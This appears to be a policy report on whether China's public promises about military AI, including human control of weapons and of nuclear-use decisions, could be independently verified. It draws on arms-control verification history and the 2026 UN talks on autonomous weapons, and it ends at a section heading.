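# Independent Verification of China's Military AI Commitments

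## What would it mean to verify a promise about military AI?

China has said publicly that its weapons will stay under human control and that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. To verify those promises independently, someone outside the Chinese government would have to gather evidence about how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), builds and uses artificial intelligence, and then judge whether the PLA's conduct is consistent with the promises. Nobody does this today for China, the United States, Russia or any other military power.

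States have decades of practice checking each other's promises about missiles, warheads and chemicals, and proposals for checking military AI borrow heavily from it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the nuclear part of that record out of concern that states might agree on rules for AI but find the agreement unworkable because they could not verify it.

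### Commitment, transparency, verification

A commitment is a state's public statement about what it will or will not do, whether or not the statement is legally binding. Transparency is openness about that conduct. Verification goes further than transparency. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying.

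Suppose a navy publicly commits that none of its drone boats will fire without an officer's order. Publishing its training manual would be a form of transparency, but the navy could leave out any chapter that casts doubt on the commitment. Verification begins when someone tests the claim, for instance by examining the fire-control software on several boats and reporting what it allows.

In UNIDIR's view, verification cannot provide certainty and does not need to. A system is good enough if it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for others to respond. Weak checks still have some value because a violator cannot know which one will expose it. They also let honest states show that they are complying. The danger is that a violator passes a weak inspection and then cites the result as proof of compliance.

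Whether verification is independent depends on who collects the evidence, who chooses what to examine, and who judges the result. A government that admits foreign inspectors but chooses which rooms they see still controls what they can find. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using criteria that included how deep the inspectors' access went, who employed them, and whether inspections started automatically or the host could delay and refuse them. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic warheads, scored highest at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never agreed on a verification protocol, scored 18.82. The team chose the weights itself, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

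In the three highest-scoring treaties, Washington and Moscow inspected each other, with no neutral body involved. Independence from the inspected state seems to matter more than neutrality, at least between two rivals of similar strength. Treaties with many members tend to need an institution, because hundreds of states cannot easily arrange to inspect one another. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

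### Weapons, advice and launch orders

"Military AI" covers several kinds of system, and a promise about one of them may leave the others untouched.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without a human carrying out those steps. This definition is close to the common wording in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), but governments still dispute it. India, Japan and Singapore want a weapon to count as autonomous only if it has all three functions. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and others answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the rules too far. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), omits "identify"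 and covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input, including those an operator can override. Under a narrow enough definition, a state can keep its promise while fielding weapons that its neighbours call autonomous.

Russia's V2U is a recent example. It is a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack. According to Ukrainian intelligence, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator.

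A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions to commanders but does not fire anything. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is one example. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation that identified Maven as the likely cause, because it had processed outdated data listing the school as a military compound. A promise to keep autonomous weapons under human control would not have applied here, because Maven is not a weapon.

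Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to receive warning of an attack and to authorise and launch its own nuclear weapons. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites, which were part of such a system, reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use.

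People often describe human control by where the human stands relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s, is an out-of-the-loop weapon.

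The labels used to describe human control of weapons are imprecise. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human "in the loop". Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what its owner permits it to do. An inspector who saw only the airframe could not tell whether an operator had to approve each target.

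Washington has not necessarily promised to keep a human in the loop, either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that Pentagon policy never used the phrase. The policy did not ban autonomous weapons, but it required most proposals for them to go through a demanding senior review.

### Four levels of oversight

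How often do states let anyone check their promises? Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements, made between 1817 and 2021, into four levels:

- **Independent verification:** an outside body has access rights and can confirm what states say they are doing.
- **Self-reporting:** states report on their own conduct and nobody checks the reports.
- **Consultation:** parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism behind them.
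- **Nothing:** the agreement contains no oversight of any kind.

The bottom level had the most agreements, nearly 40% of the total. Independent verification peaked in the 1990s, when states concluded 17 new agreements that included it. They concluded none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that this left both countries without legally binding curbs on their strategic weapons.

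The checking had stopped well before that. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, and President Putin halted access in 2023. Russia also stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry (the signals a missile transmits in a test flight), and the United States then did the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty still provided for the top level of oversight, but for about three years very little of it took place.

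Tefera and colleagues produced these figures quickly, in an online research sprint in April 2026 in which more than 20 teams had two days each, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. The underlying database is older and more careful, and a working group at the centre, which is part of Uppsala University, released its first version in June 2024. The team's work shows haste in places. It lists SALT, the American-Soviet arms limitation talks that began the series, as part of the growth of "independent inspection", but UNIDIR notes that the parties to the first SALT agreement relied solely on their own satellites and other remote means. A count of new treaties also doesn't measure how much inspection takes place under old ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, still carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according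 to Leklem and Maheshwari.

The general picture is better supported than the details. Leklem and Maheshwari found verified-compliance mechanisms in only 33 treaties, which would be about a quarter of the 128. *Who Watches the Watchers?*, an essay based on Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi's separate coding of the same 128 agreements, also concludes that hard verification is the exception. It adds that inspectors' powers and reporting duties grew together, while the inspected side's right to contest a finding lagged behind. All three teams used the same database, so they would share any errors in it.

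Tefera and colleagues argue that the durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to find out about it. This is a better account than their earlier one, which explains the boom of the 1990s by mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability. UNIDIR observes that states that trust each other settle for light checks, while enemies want strict ones.

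### The standard tools

New START combined remote surveillance, a shared database, notifications and inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Most serious verification systems combine methods in this way because each method covers gaps in the others.

Verification starts with declarations. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, each government handed over the numbers, technical characteristics and locations of its missiles, with site diagrams, and updated the data every six months. A declaration alone is only self-reporting, but it commits a state to specifics that others can later check. Once the two governments had agreed where the missiles had to be, a single missile found anywhere else was a violation.

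National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses to watch other states without their help. The method works only if the other side doesn't hide things, so Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 not to interfere with each other's surveillance or impede it by deliberate concealment. The INF Treaty went further by requiring the Soviet Union to open the sliding roofs over its SS-25 missiles on six hours' notice, so that American satellites could check that no banned SS-20s were underneath. The method favours rich states and suits large objects that sit outdoors.

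On-site inspectors can check what satellites cannot see. INF inspectors named the site they wanted only after landing in the country, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. Teams of up to ten could stay for up to 24 hours, and a quota limited the number of visits. Hosts worry that inspectors will also see unrelated secrets, so negotiators developed "managed access" rules that let hosts protect those secrets. Under START I, for example, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a fitted cover hid the warheads' design.

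Continuous monitoring keeps inspectors or equipment at a site permanently. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and went on making the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside, so the United States kept up to thirty inspectors there for thirteen years. They could check any vehicle large or heavy enough to carry a banned missile. They could also measure and X-ray what came out, and the X-ray resolution was set to show the type of missile without revealing its design. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah. Equipment can do much of this work, and the IAEA relies on cameras and seals to monitor sites continuously.

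Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection at short notice. The executive council of the treaty's organisation has 12 hours to decide whether the request is frivolous or abusive, and the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive. On paper, few powers in arms control are stronger. But no member had requested a challenge inspection by the time UNIDIR published its handbook, six years after the convention took effect. Leklem and Maheshwari say that states generally do not request one when the suspect has a great power's backing, which suggests they would also be reluctant to accuse a great power itself. Leklem and Maheshwari propose automatic triggers so that no state has to make the accusation.

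Cold War negotiators designed most of these methods for things that inspectors could count, weigh or photograph, but the facts in dispute about military AI are different. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reduces part of the problem to whether a given system contains AI and which functions that AI could control. The answers lie largely in chips and software, and even complete answers would not show what an officer did in a particular operation.

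### Where China's promises stand

China's commitments are on the lowest two steps of the Uppsala scale. Its promise about weapons reaches the second step, consultation, because other governments can question Chinese diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its promise about nuclear use is on the lowest step, where other governments have only China's word. China has accepted no duty to report on how it keeps either promise, and no outsider has a right of access. When Guterres asked for views on military AI, 31 member states replied, but submitting a position paper does not count as reporting on compliance.

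The United States publishes more than China does, including the directive that defines autonomous weapons and sets the procedure for reviewing them. This makes American policy more transparent but no easier to verify, because no foreign inspector can check whether the Pentagon follows the directive.

If China regularly reported how the PLA tests new weapons for human control, the first promise would reach the level of self-reporting, even if nobody could check the reports. Independent verification would require someone other than China to choose which weapon, unit or record to examine.

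## What has China promised, and which promises could be checked?

An inspector can check a promise only if it is clear what would break it. Between December 2021 and November 2026, China made or joined eight main statements about military AI. None of them is legally binding, and in most of them China says how all countries should behave but doesn't describe what the PLA does or will do.

### The 2021 position paper

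The earliest of the eight is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. China submitted it in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its main point is that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". The ministry also wrote that countries should make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time", meaning that a person can halt the weapon whenever necessary.

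Neither phrase is easy to apply, because the ministry did not say which weapon systems are "relevant", or whether a person has to approve each attack or only be able to stop it. The ministry also made control a requirement, but asked countries only to make efforts toward suspension.

The paper lists things China "calls for", and most items begin with what countries "need to" do. China presumably includes itself, but it can urge a standard on every country without saying that its own forces comply, or when they will.

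Some of the less prominent items would be easier to check than "human control". The ministry wanted countries to treat humans as ultimately responsible, set up a way to hold people accountable, and train operators. Armies keep records of who held command and who passed which course, and an inspector with access could check them.

### Five traits that must all be present

Eight months later, China addressed the question of which weapons states should ban. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the CCW's expert group, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these traits:

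1. It is lethal: it carries enough explosive, and has the means, to kill.
2. It is fully autonomous: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
5. It evolves: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China proposed a legal ban on weapons with all five traits, modeled on the CCW protocol against blinding lasers. A weapon that lacked even one of the traits would fall outside the ban.

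China wrote that the characteristics should "include but not limited to" these five, which could leave room to widen the banned class. But if a weapon still had to have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would shrink the class further. China also invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it did not regard the definition as finished.

Probably no military would want such a weapon, because commanders could not stop it, it would attack anyone it met, and it would change in unpredictable ways. Humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that kills regardless of target would be unlawful even without a new treaty.

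China says an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. By this it means that people can use the weapon reliably, suspend it at any time, and follow the main rules of humanitarian law: distinguishing civilians from fighters, avoiding excessive civilian harm, and taking precautions.

Some weapons fit neither class, and the working paper contains no rule for them. One example would be a missile that searches for enemy radars, runs software that never changes, and has no radio link for recalling it. It falls outside the unacceptable class because it neither evolves nor kills indiscriminately, and outside the acceptable class because nobody can suspend it.

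### A drone that its operator can recall

A loitering munition might fly over a set area for an hour while its camera and onboard software search for armoured vehicles. It then selects one and dives into it. The operator does not choose the vehicle but can call the munition back at any time before the dive.

The drone is lethal. No one intervenes during a normal flight, although the operator can, so whether the drone is fully autonomous is arguable. It lacks the remaining traits because the operator can stop it, it attacks only armoured vehicles, and its software does not learn in flight. China's proposed ban therefore does not cover it. As long as the recall works and the crew obeys humanitarian law, the drone belongs in the acceptable class.

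However, the drone would count as autonomous under the expert group's working draft of possible rules, known as the rolling text. The draft roughly describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention in those steps, as this drone can. The recall button would not change the drone's status under the draft or under the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons that an operator can override. Counting as autonomous would not make the drone illegal, but the draft rules would apply to it.

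The recall button also has to work in war. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer stop the drone, so it no longer meets China's condition that people can suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time". A drone that automatically aborts when it loses its link might still meet the condition, but one that carries on would not. China acknowledges in the working paper that states should consider battlefield conditions, but it wants each state to choose its own safeguards.

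### Why China wants a narrow definition

The technologies involved also have civilian uses, and China argues that broadening the discussion would increase disagreement among states and make any result harder to reach. It also argues that autonomy is not dangerous in itself. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may fly with almost no human help and harm nobody, because its autonomy plays no part in what China calls the "killing chain". China adds that the CCW is not meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defence and their right to use the technology peacefully.

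A definition limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would exclude reconnaissance drones just as well, so the point about those drones, though sound, does not justify requiring all five traits together.

In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum argues that China's threshold leaves out many weapons that could still break humanitarian law, for instance by failing to distinguish civilians from combatants in cluttered surroundings. He adds that it is harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous. He thinks China's position carries little risk for China, which can advocate human control while developing weapons that a person merely supervises.

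Mako attributes the stronger phrase "meaningful human control" to China, but it appears in neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper. His claim about legal weapons reviews is better supported. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 requires it to check whether its forces could use a new weapon lawfully. This duty is binding, unlike China's statements on AI, but China reveals very little about how it carries out the reviews. Mako notes that other major powers also share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

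China says it would support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but only "when the conditions are mature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). States would first have to agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. A month later, China (2025) told other CCW members that it hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible". Progress depends on agreeing on a definition, and China's own definition is one reason states have not done so.

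### One sentence in the 2023 initiative

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) is mostly about civilian AI. President Xi Jinping announced it at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, and China sent it to the UN Secretary-General with a letter dated 23 October (China, 2023). The initiative has one sentence on military AI, in which China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using the technology.

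Mako, in a Lieber Institute article, describes the initiative as stressing human oversight in military applications, but the initiative's line about keeping AI under human control refers to research and development organisations in general. In the same passage, China calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. If China applied that standard to its weapons, inspectors would have something to check, but the initiative doesn't specifically extend it to the PLA.

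### The nuclear promise made in Lima

On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the same words. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had not made this statement before.

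This promise is more authoritative than China's others because both governments put it in writing and it came from Xi himself, who chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's nuclear forces. The Chinese versions differ slightly. In the formal readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints next to the American one, the presidents "stressed" the need for human control. That readout omits a line about developing military AI prudently, which appears in the ministry's longer overview.

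The scope of the promise matters more than these differences. The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information a leader would base it on. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a wider commitment to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In May 2026 the United States again promised to keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing such decisions.

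Under the Lima wording, software could detect an attack, do Stanislav Petrov's job of judging whether the warning is real, and recommend a response. China would still keep its promise as long as a person made the decision. The Arms Control Association adds that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions of how they may use AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

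### What China repeated in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still referring other countries to the 2021 position paper in a text on "people-centered" military AI. That November, the government restated its policy in a white paper from the State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The white paper called it essential that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", but it still did not define "relevant" or "control".

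The white paper's account of nuclear policy does not mention AI or repeat the Lima promise, but the government says it is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response, areas where other countries worry about automation. It describes the command of its nuclear forces as "highly centralized". It also argues that states should decide for themselves how open to be about nuclear weapons, and that openness about intentions and policies currently matters most.

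In one passage about its own conduct, the Chinese government wrote that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it said it was advancing "military intelligence", apparently its translation of the Chinese term for bringing AI into the armed forces. It did not say what number of weapons or level of spending would amount to a race.

On 11 March 2026, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also criticised "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death. He was answering a journalist's question about reports that the American military was demanding unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran.

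Jiang's remark about war decisions comes closer than China's other statements to covering decision-support systems such as the Pentagon's Maven. But he was criticising the United States, and he did not say how much influence would be excessive or what limits the PLA observes.

Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, addressed a UN meeting on military AI on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". Taken literally, that would rule out a drone that keeps hunting for targets after it loses contact with its operator. However, Fudan published a summary and not a transcript, so little can be concluded from the exact wording.

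### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that neither side should launch a major operation "without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

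Bessent's versions would permit different things. If humans must take part in any military decision, a drone would not be allowed to choose a target alone. If humans only have to take part in launching a major operation, a general could approve an invasion and thousands of drones could then pick their own targets.

China gives a different account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's article does not mention military decisions. It presents the statement about AI as Xi's own remark and not as an agreement, although it does record an agreement on an action plan for the relationship.

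The agreement on military decisions therefore rests on what Bessent said in an interview, while Xinhua's written report contains only Xi's general remark about AI. China can be more explicit, as it was after Xi's state visit to the United States in September, when Xinhua published a numbered list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump also rejected global AI regulation on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), which makes an early move towards shared rules less likely. Other governments cannot hold China to commitments missing from its own account, even though it may well have agreed to everything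 Bessent described. The two presidents' next chance to put commitments in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What China declined to sign

Governments have also discussed military AI outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States endorsed a non-binding "call to action" on using military AI responsibly. China has not signed either of the later declarations.

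The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". It opens by addressing AI in every aspect of military affairs, from command and control to training and logistics (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024). It also includes a commitment to human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. The Chinese embassy in Seoul gave no immediate explanation, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

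That headline makes the refusal sound more specific than it was, since the Blueprint was not binding and covered much more than nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He probably did not object to that principle in September, and China may have objected to the Blueprint's broader wording or to the forum.

Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, nevertheless repeated that weapons should always remain under human control. He also said China would avoid an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency".

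According to a summary by Geopolitechs, the *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang wrote that China found principles such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the declaration would lock in Western dominance, and wanted to stay free to develop military AI while it is catching up. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it applies equally to China's own calls for a "prudent and responsible" approach. Jin thought that Washington refused because it wanted to protect its lead and its freedom to deploy new systems. He added that rules on military AI are very hard to verify, which is an obstacle for both countries because each fears that the other would cheat.

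### Turning the promises into tests

A testable claim specifies a weapon or system, what a person must do or be able to do, and under what conditions. The claims in the middle column below are possible rewordings, which China has not made or accepted.

| China's position | A claim an inspector could test | What is wrong with the present wording |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant weapons must be under human control (2021 position paper, repeated up to 2026) | "This type of drone cannot attack until an operator approves the target." | Cannot be tested as worded. China has not said which weapons are relevant or what the human must do. |
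| People can suspend a weapon at any time (2021 position paper, 2022 working paper) | "An operator can stop this drone until its final dive, and it aborts if it loses its radio link." | Close to testable, but in 2021 China asked only for "efforts", and it has not said what should happen under jamming. |
| Humans bear final responsibility, and operators receive training (2021 position paper) | "Every unit with this weapon has a named responsible officer and can show training records for its operators." | China sets no minimum standard for either. |
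| States should ban weapons with all five traits (2022 working paper) | "No weapon in PLA service has all five traits." | A proposal for a treaty, not a promise. Almost any real weapon would pass. |
| Countries should be prudent and responsible with military AI (2023 initiative) | None | Cannot be tested. It does not require or rule out any particular act. |
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | "No launch order can go out unless an authorised person takes a specific action." | Clear about the decision, but silent on AI in warning and advice. A test would touch some of China's most closely guarded secrets. |
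| China will not engage in an AI arms race (2025 white paper) | None | Cannot be tested. China gives no limit on numbers, spending or capability. |
| AI should not "excessively" affect war decisions (defence ministry, March 2026) | "Officers must record their own reasons before they approve a target that software proposed." | Cannot be tested as worded. "Excessively" has no threshold, and Jiang was criticising the United States. |
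| China will maintain policy transparency (A Coruña, 2026) | "China has published its rules for approving and using autonomous weapons." | China has not said what it will publish. Anyone could check the reworded claim without visiting China. |
| Humans take part in military decisions that involve AI (Bessent's account of Shenzhen, 2026) | "A named officer authorised each operation above an agreed size." | Missing from Xinhua's report, and Bessent's own versions differ in scope. |

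## Why does no independent body check military AI claims?

If China adopted one of the testable claims in the table above, no organisation would have the authority to test it. The CCW would be the natural place to create one, because governments have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade. But the rules they have drafted so far leave each state to judge its own compliance.

### The December 2025 draft

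The expert group (GGE on LAWS) entered its last year of talks with a new version of its draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). The *Rolling text* sets fairly specific rules for using autonomous weapons. States should limit the types of target a weapon can attack, the area and time in which it operates, and the number of attacks it can make on its own. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build it to destroy or disable itself.

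The provisions on compliance are thinner:

- Before deploying a weapon, a state should review whether its use would be lawful and test it in realistic conditions. It should review the weapon again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets.
- States can voluntarily exchange their review practices, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets.
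- If an incident may have broken humanitarian law, the state must have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate it.

The draft has no inspectors, no duty to report to other governments, and no procedure for a state that suspects another of cheating. Suppose an autonomous drone hits a bus full of civilians. The government that approved the drone before deployment would also investigate the attack. It would not have to show anyone the review or the findings, so other governments would have to take its word that both were honest.

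Some participants complained about this at an online consultation in January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). A few objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. Another criticised a clause that would let states keep small numbers of unlawful weapons for training and developing countermeasures. The chair's team had taken the clause from the Convention on Cluster Munitions but left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. One delegation asked for effective oversight of how states develop the weapons, although it may have meant oversight by each state's own authorities.

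### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Officially it was still 4 September, because the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock. Nearly 130 countries agreed, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The report did not add an outside check. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, In den Bosch told diplomats the following week that the report contained a description of autonomous weapons, prohibitions, a requirement for human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability. None of these gives anyone outside a state the right to examine its weapons or records.

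The provision on legal reviews may have become firmer. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate listed it among several paragraphs that used "must" where the December draft had "should". But she added that Türkiye took "must" to refer only to duties each state already had, according to a United Nations transcript of that session. Each state would therefore carry out its own reviews under its own obligations. She also said for the record that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data, which inspectors might well need to see.

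Other changes made the text less useful to a future inspector. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the final version left out, including references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. If a weapon is traceable, investigators can reconstruct how it came to carry out a particular attack. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

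The group did settle one point that could help with verification. In den Bosch recorded that a weapon counts as autonomous based on what it can do, regardless of its main function or its designers' intent. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even if its crews always flew it by hand. An inspector could in principle look for such a mode in the weapon itself, without knowing how anyone had used it.

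The adopted text also has an exception that could apply to the loitering munition from the previous section. The munition would probably fall outside the description if officers had chosen a particular tank column beforehand and sent it against that column.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seventy of the convention's 128 parties already wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the CCW works by consensus, so any one party could block negotiations.

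*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the talks. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets because delegations had not agreed on them. "Instrument" had appeared as an alternative to "protocol", and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

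By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the supporters of a treaty had weakened their proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer settled whether the result would be binding. Russia still refused, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Delegates said privately that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

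The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding, according to the legal news service Jurist. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the talks' weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and in September its delegate had said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. That view would be hard to reconcile with independent verification, because inspectors need a common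 standard.

In public, China was more accommodating than Russia and the United States. Its delegate welcomed the expert group's report in September, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Neither Løvold nor Jurist names China among the states that blocked negotiations in November. But China has long said it will support a binding treaty only when conditions are mature. Because Russia and the United States resisted openly, China did not have to reveal whether it would have accepted the majority's protocol. It can still veto whatever the group drafts by 2028.

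Russian and American opposition explains why no binding rule on autonomous weapons exists, but it does not fully explain why nobody checks military AI claims. The majority's protocol would have started from the expert group's text, which does not provide for inspectors. Supporters might have added them during negotiations, but they would have needed the consent of the states whose weapons inspectors would most want to see.

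The consensus rule also affects what diplomats bother to propose. In March 2026, Pakistan's delegate recalled that tired delegations went through the report at one or two in the morning at the end of the 2023 session and "ended up deleting almost everything", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A clause on inspections would be easy to delete in those conditions.

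### How China voted at the UN General Assembly

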